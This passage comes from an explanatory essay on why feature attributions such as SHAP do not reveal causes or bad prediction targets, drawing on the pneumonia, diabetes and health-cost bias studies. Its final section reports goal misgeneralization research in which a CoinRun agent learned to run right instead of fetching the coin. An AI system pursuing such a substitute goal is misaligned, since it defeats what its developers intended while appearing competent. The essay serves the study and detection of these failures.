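The model response is therefore 0.35 at both lenders. The causal effect is how much an outcome in the world would change if someone intervened on a factor. The missed payment's causal effect is 0.35 at the high-fee lender and zero at the low-fee lender, but its SHAP value is 0.25 at both. According to Sarpong and Commey, most attributions are associational and become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which analysts rarely state and which seldom hold.

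### Confounding

Job loss is a confounder at the low-fee lender, meaning that it causes both the feature and the outcome. In a causal diagram, where each arrow runs from a cause to its effect, this looks like

$$\text{missed payment} \leftarrow \text{job loss} \rightarrow \text{default}.$$

Job loss causes both the missed payment and the default, so the two are correlated even though the missed payment doesn't cause the default. A model trained to predict default will use that correlation, and should, because job loss isn't among its inputs and a missed payment is the best sign of it in the data. The prediction and the attribution are both sound, but a reader would be wrong to take the attribution as evidence that payment holidays would reduce defaults.

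Reading an attribution as a cause could do serious harm in a hospital. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) trained a model on 195,901 patients to predict which of them would be readmitted within 30 days of going home. The model adds up terms that each depend on one or two features, so readers can see how much each term contributes to a patient's prediction. For one patient with a predicted probability of 0.93, the six largest contributions all came from drugs given during the last stay, including two cancer drugs, two steroids and a drug for chemotherapy nausea. Together, the six contributions added more than 1.5 to the log-odds, which multiplies the predicted odds of readmission by more than four.

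Caruana and colleagues take the drug doses as a sign that the cancer may not be responding well and that the patient is on aggressive chemotherapy. On that view, the severity of the illness is the confounder, since it leads both to the drugs and to the return to hospital. Somebody who took these contributions for causes would want to stop the drugs. Some of the drugs may also do harm, but the contributions don't separate that harm from the effect of severity. A better explanation method wouldn't separate them either, because the contributions are already exact. Caruana and colleagues write that their model is not causal and that human experts have to infer the reasons behind the numbers.

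### Mediation and the pneumonia case

A mediator is a variable through which a cause has its effect. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, use the example of bicycle rentals:

$$\text{season} \rightarrow \text{temperature} \rightarrow \text{rentals}.$$

Suppose a model that predicts bike rentals receives both season and temperature but uses only temperature. SHAP with marginal averaging, which fills in unknown features without regard to the known ones, then gives season an attribution of zero. That is correct for the model, but season does affect rentals, so a reader who took the zero as a fact about cyclists would be wrong. Heskes and colleagues point out that the same thing happens to any root cause that works through other features, such as a genetic marker.

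Mediation can cause more serious trouble when the mediator is missing from the data. In the mid-1990s, a large project in the United States compared ways of predicting death from pneumonia, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients as outpatients. Caruana and colleagues report that neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. The AUC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

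The project also tried a system that learned readable rules. It was less accurate, but one of its rules stood out: patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern in the data was real. Asthmatic patients who came in with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients:

$$\text{asthma} \rightarrow \text{intensive care} \rightarrow \text{survival}.$$

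In slides, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. A hospital that used the model to decide admissions might have sent asthmatic patients home because they were "low risk", denying them the care that made their risk low.

The problem came to light through a readable model and knowledge of how hospitals treat asthmatic patients. No local attribution was involved, and SHAP and LIME did not exist yet. The researchers concluded that if the rule learner had found the pattern, the neural networks had surely found it too. They knew several ways to repair the networks, but they worried that the networks might have learned other patterns of the same kind that nobody could see. For instance, pregnant women might also get aggressive treatment and look safe as a result. So the researchers used logistic regression. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could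 see that weight and change it.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained their additive model on one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features. The model was slightly more accurate than logistic regression and random forests, and it learned the same asthma pattern. It also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, patterns the earlier researchers had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier and more aggressive care, and they recommend investigating further before repairing the model.

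SHAP might have helped a doctor catch this, but only if someone had looked at the explanation for an asthmatic patient. If a neural network had learned the pattern, SHAP would probably have given asthma a negative attribution for that patient, and an alert doctor might have asked why. The attribution could not have answered that question, because it would have been the same if some asthma medicine really did protect the lungs. In that case, sending the patients home could have been safe.

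The pneumonia case is also harder than ordinary confounding, because asthma may truly have lowered a patient's chance of dying under the care hospitals were giving, by getting them into intensive care. This effect would disappear if using the model changed who got that care. Caruana (2022) therefore says in his slides that the original model is right for a health insurer, which only needs to know how patients fare under existing treatment, but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide treatment.

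### Common effects and the diabetes example

Attributions can also suggest a causal link between two things that aren't even correlated. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood-sugar test. Both the carbohydrate in the breakfast and diabetes raise the reading:

$$\text{carbohydrate} \rightarrow \text{blood sugar} \leftarrow \text{diabetes}.$$

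Blood sugar is a common effect, or collider, of eating breakfast and having diabetes. The two are independent in this example, but they become related once we know the blood sugar. If the reading is high and the patient has just eaten, the breakfast explains it, and diabetes becomes less likely.

A simplified version makes the attribution easy to calculate. Let D be 1 for a person with diabetes and 0 otherwise, and let C be 1 for a person who has eaten carbohydrate. One person in ten has diabetes, half have eaten, and the two are independent. Blood sugar is

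$$G = D + C.$$

A model that receives G and C can predict diabetes perfectly by calculating G − C.

A person with G = 1 and C = 1 has eaten and doesn't have diabetes, so the prediction is 0. One person in ten has diabetes, so the average prediction is 0.1. The average of G is 0.6. With marginal averaging, the value is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 when only C is known, and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 when only G is known.

- Reveal C, then G. The prediction goes from 0.1 to −0.4 to 0. Carbohydrate contributes −0.5 and blood sugar contributes +0.4.
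- Reveal G, then C. It goes from 0.1 to 0.5 to 0. Blood sugar again contributes +0.4 and carbohydrate −0.5.

The attributions are therefore −0.5 for carbohydrate and +0.4 for blood sugar. (The value of −0.4 is impossible as a probability. It comes from the impossible cases that marginal averaging creates, here people who have eaten but have a blood sugar of 0.)

Carbohydrate has no effect on diabetes in this example, though a reader might conclude that it is protective. The model uses C only to correct the blood-sugar reading for breakfast, which is sensible, and the attribution of −0.5 correctly describes this use. The +0.4 for blood sugar isn't a causal effect either, since diabetes raises blood sugar here and not the other way round. A drug that lowered the reading would lower the model's prediction, but the patient would still have diabetes.

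Conditional averaging, which uses only cases that share the known values, makes the misleading number smaller. Each feature then gets −0.05. But carbohydrate still appears to lower the risk. Martin and Haufe use conditional averages in their own version, which is more realistic:

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,D + \text{noise}.$$

Here C is the amount of carbohydrate eaten, which averages 60, and 15 per cent of patients have diabetes. A patient with a reading of 115 has about a 90 per cent probability of diabetes if they have eaten nothing, but less than 0.1 per cent if they have eaten an average breakfast. High carbohydrate intake therefore gets negative Shapley values in the plots.

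Readers will probably reject the idea that a big breakfast prevents diabetes, but only because they already know how breakfast, blood sugar and diabetes are related. Martin and Haufe also simulate patients who have fasted, with body mass index, blood glucose and long-term average blood sugar as the features. In this simulation, body mass index really does raise the risk of diabetes, yet a high value gets a negative Shapley value overall, because both sugar measurements are common effects of body mass index and diabetes.

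The next example uses real measurements of proteins in cells, where the task is to predict the level of one protein from the others. Many cells with a high level of the protein P38 get negative Shapley values for it, even though P38 alone shows no such pattern. Few people have enough intuition about P38 to notice that these values could mislead them.

### Attributions as research findings

Researchers use attributions to draw conclusions about the world. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 700 business papers that cited SHAP or LIME and found 150 that had used one of them to explain a model, including 109 in top journals. In 42 per cent of these 150 papers, the researchers used the explanations to draw conclusions about the data and not just about the model. They typically claimed that a feature had a positive or negative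 impact on the outcome, mattered more than another feature, or was among the most important. One paper used SHAP to infer what drives hotel guests' satisfaction and advised managers to plan their services accordingly.

Ragodos and colleagues tested whether such claims are safe even when they avoid the word "cause". They simulated data in which the outcome was a linear function of the features, then checked whether SHAP and LIME recovered each feature's marginal effect, or how the outcome differs with that feature when the others are held fixed. The explanations usually failed to match the true effects, even in sign, and did worse as the number of features grew. They failed even when the features were independent, the model had all the relevant ones, and its predictions were accurate.

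For SHAP, much of this failure comes from the sign flip that also affected below-average incomes in the loan example. Ragodos and colleagues suggest dividing each SHAP value by the feature's distance from its average. Averaging the explanations of several accurate models also helped somewhat, but combining SHAP with LIME did not. None of these repairs removed the problem completely, and Ragodos and colleagues recommend using explanations to propose hypotheses that are then tested by other means. Even a perfect repair would recover only marginal effects, which they note are not causal effects unless further conditions hold, such as having no relevant variable missing from the data.

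Correlation between the features makes this problem worse. Cickovic and Serafino (2026) ran a simulation for *Explainability in machine learning*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, which publishes its contributors' views rather than the Bank's. They generated datasets with 50,000 rows and 50 features, and calculated the outcome as a linear combination of the features plus noise. The features were independent in one version and correlated in the other, mostly weakly, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20.

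They trained a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient-boosting model and a neural network on each dataset, and applied four explanation methods. They then compared each method's ranking of the features with the ranking by the true coefficients, and repeated the exercise 500 times. When the features were independent, the two rankings agreed almost perfectly. With correlated features, the median rank correlation for the top ten features typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and in some runs the correlation was negative. Some of the three most important features sometimes dropped out of the top ten.

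This is worrying because it happened in a simple simulation, where the relationship is linear and nothing relevant is missing. But the simulation doesn't show that the problem is specific to local attributions. Only SHAP and LIME explain single predictions, while the other two methods, partial dependence plots and permutation importance, describe a model's behaviour over a whole dataset.

Comparing an explanation's ranking of features with the coefficients that generated the data also mixes errors in the model with errors in the explanation. If a random forest relies on a feature that is merely correlated with an important one, a perfectly faithful explanation of that forest would rank the correlated feature highly and would count as wrong. Cickovic and Serafino conclude that the methods obscure the "drivers of a model's behaviour", but comparing rankings with the true coefficients cannot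 establish this. The linear regression could help to separate the errors, because its fitted coefficients can be compared with both the true ones and the explanation. The distinction matters less to somebody who wants to learn about the world, since both errors lead to the wrong ranking.

### Different models of the same world

Equally good models of the same data can also have different attributions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* compares the SHAP values of pairs of models that gave the same yes-or-no answer for a case, with 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets. In 35.4 per cent of them, the rank correlation between the two sets of values was below 0.5, which the paper counts as substantial disagreement. Models of the same type mostly agreed, but tree-based models often disagreed with linear ones. In one example, both models rate a defendant as high-risk, but the largest factor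 is prior convictions in one explanation and age in the other.

The causes of reoffending don't depend on which software a court uses. If the attributions for two programs rank the factors differently, at most one ranking can be the correct ranking of the causes, and we can't tell which from the attributions.

The paper is a single-author preprint and should be read with some care. Its "prediction-equivalent" models give the same labels but can give different scores. One model might put a defendant's risk at 55 per cent and the other at 95 per cent, so it would not be surprising if their explanations differed.

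The paper also includes a theorem that the gap between tree-based and linear models persists with unlimited data whenever the true process contains an interaction between features. Results from 24 finite datasets cannot establish this, and the argument for it relies on the weak assumption that agreement on labels forces two tree-based models towards the same function. Identical functions get identical SHAP values against the same background, so the disagreement in SHAP values must come from differences in the models' scores or from inputs outside the data. The counts are still useful evidence that the explanation a reviewer gets can depend on the choice of model.

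### Interventions on the model's inputs

One causal interpretation of SHAP avoids these problems by claiming less. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) distinguish a person's real features from the algorithm's inputs. The two are normally equal, but we can change an input without changing the person. The inputs cause the output, because the computer calculates one from the other. Janzing and colleagues then ask what the average output would be if we set some inputs to the person's values and let the rest vary as they naturally do.

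They write the question with Judea Pearl's do-operator, where do(X = x) means that somebody sets X to x, as opposed to merely observing it. The answer is the marginal average:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

Marginal SHAP values are built from the causal effects of the inputs on the model's output. This requires knowing only that the inputs determine the output, which is true by construction. Janzing and colleagues say they do not mean causal relations outside the computer, where the outcome may even cause the features. In the diabetes example, their interpretation supports reading the −0.5 attributed to carbohydrate as a statement about the model.

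The same average can equal a causal effect in the world, but only under strong conditions. The model's prediction must match the true average outcome for every combination of features. The other features must also account for every common cause of the feature and the outcome, and changing the feature must not change them. The loan formula meets these conditions at the high-fee lender. When only the missed payment is known, its value is 0.375, the default rate the lender would see if every applicant missed a payment. At the low-fee lender, forcing everyone to miss a payment would leave the default rate at 0.155.

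### Adding causal knowledge about the features

Heskes and colleagues think Janzing and colleagues leave out too much, because people normally explain things by their causes in the world, and a change in one feature often changes others. Their causal Shapley values therefore apply the do-operator to the real features. For example, if season is known and temperature is not, temperature takes values usual for that season.

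They compare two days at 13 degrees, one in autumn and one in winter. Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly average is 12 degrees and the model predicts 100 more rentals for each extra degree. The prediction for both days is then 100 rentals above the average.

| Day at 13 degrees | Usual for the season | Marginal SHAP: season | Marginal SHAP: temperature | Causal Shapley: season | Causal Shapley: temperature |
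|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 14 degrees | 0 | +100 | +100 | 0 |
| Winter | 4 degrees | 0 | +100 | −400 | +500 |

Marginal SHAP gives the same explanation for both days. The causal version accounts for 13 degrees being warm for winter, and it credits season with its effect through temperature.

Interpreting an attribution as a causal effect requires knowledge from outside the model and the data. Heskes and colleagues show this with four causal structures for two features: the first affects the second, the second affects the first, an unrecorded factor affects both, or each affects the other. All four produce the same distribution of the features, and the same model, which uses only the second feature, is applied to each. Marginal SHAP gives the same attributions for all four structures, and so does the standard version with conditional averaging. Causal Shapley values give the first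 feature credit only if it affects the second. They therefore require a causal diagram as well as the model, the case and the background. Heskes and colleagues also offer a method for analysts who know only part of the diagram.

But causal Shapley values still describe how the model's output would change if somebody changed the features in the world, not how the outcome would change. In the diabetes example, the attribution for carbohydrate shrinks from −0.5 to −0.25 because the method accounts for eating raising blood sugar. It doesn't reach zero because in one of the two feature orders, the method first fixes blood sugar at 1 and then sets carbohydrate to 1, and this second step lowers the model's output from 0.5 to 0. Martin and Haufe find the same misleading negative sign when they apply causal Shapley values to their own version of the example.

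### Learning the diagram from data

Most analysts don't have a causal diagram, so Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal SHAP*, try to infer one from the data. They use the PC algorithm, which starts by linking every pair of variables and removes a link if the two variables are independent, either on their own or given some of the others. It then works out the direction of as many of the remaining links as it can. A second algorithm estimates the strength of each effect. Causal SHAP multiplies each feature's contribution to the prediction by that feature's share of the estimated effects on the outcome, then rescales the results so they add up to the usual total.

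An algorithm like this replaces expert knowledge with assumptions, and the standard PC algorithm assumes that no common cause is missing from the data. The two lenders' records have exactly the same statistical distribution, so any algorithm that uses only the records must produce the same diagram for both. With enough data, the PC algorithm would conclude that missed payments cause default, because missed payments and short histories are independent of each other but both are related to default. That conclusion is right for the high-fee lender but wrong for the low-fee lender, where the unrecorded job losses cause the defaults.

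The results of Causal SHAP are also hard to interpret, because they depend on both the model and causal relationships in the world. Ng and colleagues prove that a feature with no causal path to the outcome gets zero, even if the model relies on it heavily. The rescaling then spreads that feature's share over the others, which would mislead an auditor who wants to know what the model uses. In the diabetes example, neither carbohydrate nor blood sugar has any effect on diabetes, so all the estimated effects are zero and the formula for the shares divides zero by zero.

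### Explaining the outcome instead of the model

Martin and Haufe give up on explaining a particular model. Their cc-Shapley values concern the outcome itself, and they treat the feature of interest differently from the other features, which they call its context. They observe the feature and intervene on the context. For a feature X and a context S, its importance is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[Y \mid X, do(S)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[Y \mid do(S)\bigr],$$

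where Y is the outcome. They average this over the possible contexts with the usual Shapley weights. Setting blood sugar by intervention cuts its link to both breakfast and diabetes, so knowing about the breakfast no longer reveals anything about diabetes. Carbohydrate gets exactly zero.

To do this, Martin and Haufe need a causal diagram that includes the outcome as well as the features, and they assume that it leaves out no common causes. They acknowledge that a valid diagram is hard to get and often takes expert knowledge. In one experiment with 3,000 simulated systems, they didn't need to know the diagram in advance, but only because the relationships were linear and the noise had a distribution that lets an algorithm recover the diagram's arrows. They also have to fit two models for every feature and every context, and the number of contexts doubles with each added feature.

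The values from Martin and Haufe's method are still not causal effects. Blood sugar gets −0.05 for the person in the simplified example and 0.9 for somebody with diabetes who has also eaten, although it is an effect of diabetes, not a cause. Martin and Haufe intend this, because blood sugar is informative about diabetes and they think a measure of relevance should reflect that. They contrast their method with do-Shapley, by Jung and colleagues, which intervenes on all the features and measures only causal contributions to the outcome, so it gives both carbohydrate and blood sugar a value of zero.

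The table compares the methods for the person with G = 1 and C = 1.

| Method | Carbohydrate | Blood sugar | Causal knowledge from outside | What the numbers concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP, as Janzing and colleagues interpret it | −0.50 | +0.40 | Only that inputs determine the output | The model |
| Causal Shapley values | −0.25 | +0.15 | How the features affect one another, at least in part | The model's prediction if the features changed in the world |
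| Causal SHAP | undefined | undefined | Assumptions that let an algorithm learn the diagram | A mixture of the model and the world |
| cc-Shapley | 0 | −0.05 | The full diagram, including the outcome | How informative a feature is about the outcome |
| do-Shapley | 0 | 0 | The full diagram, including the outcome | Causal effects on the outcome |

Only do-Shapley gives the causal effects on diabetes. Its values are zero because the diagram has no arrow from either feature to diabetes, and they don't depend on the trained model. Cickovic and Serafino observe that most practical machine-learning projects don't have a well-specified causal diagram. A bank that wants to know whether payment holidays prevent defaults would need one, or it could offer the holidays to a random half of its customers and count the defaults in each half.

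## Why an attribution cannot show that the model predicts the right thing

A trial of payment holidays would count defaults however the bank records them, and the two lenders record them differently. Lenders care about how much money they will lose, and neither record quite measures that.

The recorded quantity that a model learns to predict is its target. The intended quantity is what the decision-maker cares about, and the target stands in for it. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, list both for eight deployed systems, including these four:

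| System | Intended quantity | Target | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Risk before trial | Re-arrest within two years, or failure to appear in court | Whether to release a defendant, or what bail to set |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Child maltreatment | Placement in foster care, or several referrals within two years | Whether to investigate a family |
| Upstart | Creditworthiness | Repayment or future salary | Whether to lend, and at what rate |
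| ImpactPro | Medical risk | Healthcare costs | Whether to offer a patient extra care |

A model can predict its target accurately and still be a poor guide to the quantity it was meant to estimate, because the target may be a poor proxy for that quantity. An attribution divides the model's prediction among the input features, and the calculation is the same whether the target is a good proxy or a bad one.

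### How an attribution absorbs the error

Take all the people who share the feature values x, and let q(x) be the average of the intended quantity among them. The model's prediction is then q(x) plus an error, e(x), which is simply the difference between the two. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are linear, so each feature's attribution is also a sum:

$$\phi_i(f) = \phi_i(q) + \phi_i(e).$$

The software computes only the left-hand side. It can't separate the two parts on the right, because any candidate for the intended quantity gives the same left-hand side once the model's error relative to it is added.

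Suppose a hospital uses a model that predicts cost to find patients who need extra care. The model predicts 1,000 dollars for each chronic condition plus 300 for each visit to a doctor last year. One patient has four conditions and made one visit, while the average patient has two conditions and made five visits. The model predicts 4,300 dollars for this patient, and its average prediction is 3,500. Because the model is linear, each SHAP value is the coefficient times the patient's difference from the average, which gives +2,000 for the conditions and −1,200 for the visits.

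The patient may have made only one visit because the nearest clinic is two hours away, but a caseworker could easily read the −1,200 as a sign of low need.

Suppose the hospital uses this model in two towns with the same mix of patients. In the first, everyone can easily see a doctor, people with few visits have mild conditions, and the care a person needs costs exactly what the model predicts. In the second, the number of visits depends only on how close a person lives to the clinic, and each chronic condition requires 1,750 dollars of care. Average need is 3,500 dollars in both towns.

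| | Conditions | Visits | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution of predicted cost, both towns | +2,000 | −1,200 | +800 |
| First town: part due to need | +2,000 | −1,200 | +800 |
| First town: part due to error | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second town: part due to need | +3,500 | 0 | +3,500 |
| Second town: part due to error | −1,500 | −1,200 | −2,700 |

The patient needs 4,300 dollars of care in the first town and 7,000 in the second. If the hospital offers extra care to anyone with a prediction above 5,000, it refuses this patient in both towns, which is a mistake in the second. A caseworker there who distrusts the −1,200 for visits and removes it raises the prediction to 5,500, which is still 1,500 too low. The rest of the error is in the +2,000 for chronic conditions, which looks sensible.

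Some errors in the target don't affect the attributions at all. If the target leaves out 2,000 dollars of need for every patient, the attributions stay the same, because a constant adds nothing to any feature's attribution. Attributions also don't reflect differences between patients that the features don't capture. Two patients who each have four conditions and one visit get the same attributions, even if one is healthy enough to stay at home and the other can't get to the clinic.

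### The health programme that predicted cost

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used commercial model that substituted cost for need. US health systems use such models to choose patients for care management programmes, which offer help such as dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply these models to roughly 200 million people a year.

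The researchers had unusually good access to the model's inputs, scores and target. The inputs came from one year of insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs. The developer had deliberately left out race. The target was total medical spending in the following year.

They compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as white at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Patients above the 97th percentile of the score automatically qualified for consideration by the programme. At that percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol.

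Yet the model predicted its target, cost, about equally well for both groups. Among the 5 per cent of patients with the highest scores, Black patients later incurred average costs of 35,541 dollars and white patients 34,059. Anyone who checked the model only against costs would have found little sign of bias.

Both results hold because Black patients cost 1,801 dollars a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons. Poorer patients, even those with insurance, find it harder to get to appointments or take time off work, and some Black patients trust the health system less or get different treatment from doctors. Black patients also had lower spending on surgery and specialists and higher spending on emergency visits and dialysis.

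To estimate how much this mattered, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally healthy. This raised the share of Black patients in the automatically selected group from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault by comparing the scores with separate measurements of health, without using attributions. A faithful attribution would have described the cost model correctly. If the model gave a sick patient a lower score because of low past spending, the attribution for past spending would have been negative. That would have been correct, since low past spending does predict low future spending. Completeness wouldn't have helped either, because two patients with the same score have attributions that add up to the same total against the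 same background, however much their health differs.

### What changed with a different target

The researchers then trained three models of their own on the same kind of data, changing only the target. The first predicted total cost, the second avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's score.

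| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models identified expensive and sick patients reasonably well, so ordinary measures of accuracy gave little reason to prefer one target to another. But the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first model to the third.

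Doctors did little to correct the scores, although they received extra information from health records and claims for patients above the 55th percentile, and a prompt to consider the programme. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Random selection among people with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, and the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.83). Selecting the patients with the worst predicted health at each level of the score would have given 26.9 per cent.

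Obermeyer and colleagues took their results to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the problem. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers then kept the model's inputs and training process but replaced future cost with an index that combined cost and health. The excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758. Some improvement was to be expected, because the new target included a prediction of health and the test measured health. Still, the reduction is strong evidence that the target caused most of the gap, since the rest of the process stayed the same.

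Whether cost was the wrong target depends on what the programme was for, which isn't recorded in the model, the case or the background. Obermeyer and colleagues call the manufacturer's choice reasonable, because the programme existed partly to save money and the Society of Actuaries also judged ten widely used tools by how well they predicted cost. Cost would have been the right target for a health system that only wanted to find expensive patients.

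### Checking a measurement

Social scientists have long worked with quantities that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or social class. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) apply methods from the social sciences to computer systems. They call the unobservable quantity a construct and the step from the construct to recorded numbers its operationalisation. They argue that many of the harms discussed in fairness research come from a mismatch between the two.

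The first of the two checks they propose is reliability, meaning that a measurement should stay the same when the thing it measures hasn't changed. They cite a New York teacher with 26 years of experience who scored 6 out of 100 on a measure of teaching effectiveness one year and 96 the next. His teaching probably didn't change that much. An attribution could have correctly divided either score among the model's inputs without showing whether the score measured good teaching.

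The second is validity, or whether the numbers mean what people take them to mean. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects and treat each as a matter of degree. Some of them would have exposed the problem with healthcare costs:

- Content validity asks whether the measure covers the construct and nothing else. Costs reflect access to care as well as health.
- Discriminant validity asks whether the measure varies with something it shouldn't. Black people in the United States tend to be in worse health, so their small share of the selected patients was suspicious.
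- Predictive validity asks whether the measure predicts related facts that didn't go into it. Patients with equal predicted costs turned out to have unequal health.

An attribution is most useful for checking what Jacobs and Wallach call face validity, or whether the measurements look plausible. They consider this check necessary but subjective, and weak on its own. The other checks need a clear definition of the construct or data from outside the model. Even outside data can mislead if they share the model's fault. Jacobs and Wallach point out that COMPAS scores would probably agree with those of other models that use arrests in place of crimes. This agreement would not show that any of these models measures crime.

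*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses the same framework to question the newer practice of having large language models act as judges, where a model's verdict stands in for the quality that people want to assess.

### Decisions built on predictions

Wang and colleagues use the term predictive optimization for systems that predict a person's future with machine learning and then make decisions about that person based on the prediction. One of the seven flaws they identify is a mismatch between the target and what the model is meant to predict. They argue that some mismatch is nearly always present, and that it undermines a developer's claim of accuracy because the accuracy figure measures how well the model predicts the target. For example, a court's model may predict re-arrest well but reoffending badly, especially where the police arrest members of one group more readily.

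Another of the seven flaws would remain even if the target were perfect. A good prediction doesn't necessarily lead to a good decision. Wang and colleagues describe a student who is likely to drop out because they are moving to another city. Extra tutoring would do little for this student but might keep a struggling one in school, and the predicted risk could be the same for both. The health programme also has this problem. Obermeyer and colleagues note that its aim was to find the patients who would benefit most, and that health systems assumed these were the patients with the greatest needs. The programme therefore used need as a proxy for benefit and cost as a proxy for need, and their study tested only the second proxy.

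Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) return to this gap in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, a working paper whose authors include all four who wrote *Against Predictive Optimization*. They start by observing that developers design many automated decision systems to solve prediction problems.

Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems should count as illegitimate until their developers show otherwise, and they list 27 questions for developers to answer. They examined eight systems for all seven flaws and found at least some evidence in every case, though by their own grading much of it is partial or circumstantial. They also say design changes can't easily fix the flaws. The health programme suggests this is too pessimistic about targets, since changing the target removed most of the measured gap. Obermeyer and colleagues call label biases "fixable", but they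 could fix this one only because they had independent measurements of health. A court that wants to predict crime has no comparable record of the crimes people actually commit, so the pessimism is more convincing there.

### When a feature looks out of place

Attributions can still help people notice a bad target. In the cost example, a nurse who knows the patient might see an attribution of −1,200 for few visits and object that the patient can't get to the clinic. That objection could lead the hospital to ask what the model predicts and why.

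This works only if the feature looks wrong to the person reading the attribution, and often it will look right. In a model that predicts re-arrest, previous arrests should raise the prediction, so a judge has no reason to be surprised by a large positive attribution for them. If the police arrested this defendant more often because of where he lives, the feature and the target are distorted in the same way, and the relationship between them looks normal. Past costs look just as natural in a model of future costs. The error can also be spread over hundreds of diagnosis and procedure codes, so that no single attribution stands out. Or it can come from something that isn't among the features, such as race in the health programme.

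A strange attribution also does not show that the target is wrong. In the diabetes example, the model predicted diabetes itself and made no errors, yet carbohydrate received an attribution of −0.5. A reviewer who treats every surprising attribution as evidence of a wrong target will raise false alarms.

It is often easier to question the target directly, without using attributions. Anyone who learned that the health programme's model predicted spending could have asked whether sick people ever spend too little.

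### The agent that went right

The health programme's developer chose a poor target, and the model learned it well. A model can also learn the wrong objective from a good target. One example comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error to take actions that earn a reward.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, so the reward matched what the researchers wanted. In all 100,000 training levels, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

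Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles skilfully. Going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward on the training levels, so scores on those levels could not show which of the two the agent had learned. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal.

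The researchers also tried attribution. The agent had an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated how much reward was still to come. For each pixel on the screen, the researchers calculated the gradient of the critic's estimate, a simpler method than Integrated Gradients. The maps highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin. The gradients' signs were hard to interpret (dangerous buzzsaws sometimes appeared to raise the estimate), so the researchers looked only at their sizes. They concluded that the maps alone could show only that the wall seemed more important than the coin, and that the coin might still matter somewhat.

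Two experiments had clearer results. The researchers compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin, and found that the coin made no discernible difference. They then changed the end wall so that the agent could pass through it. The critic's estimate was highest just in front of the wall, so an agent seeking the highest estimate would have stayed there. Instead, the agent went through the wall and kept going right all 114 times it got that far. Somebody who had inferred the agent's goal from the critic's maps would have wrongly guessed that the goal was to reach the wall.

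Success rates can also mislead. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, but a baseline that only moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50 per cent by bumping into it.

More varied training helps an agent learn the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when just 2 per cent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere in the level. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) scores its agents on both the intended goal and the likely substitute, using levels where the two lead to different behaviour. The agents that did badly on the intended goal did well on the substitute, which rules out the explanation that they couldn't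 play those levels.

It is hard to guess which substitute an agent will learn. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, following colour rather than shape. In a larger study, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested 108 agents, each on 276 pairs of objects in simple mazes, and found that shape usually mattered more than colour. Agents trained on one goal and then another often kept some attraction to the first, and reversing the order could change what an agent ended up pursuing. Brown and Young could predict many of these preferences from the training history, though only in what they describe as a toy setting.

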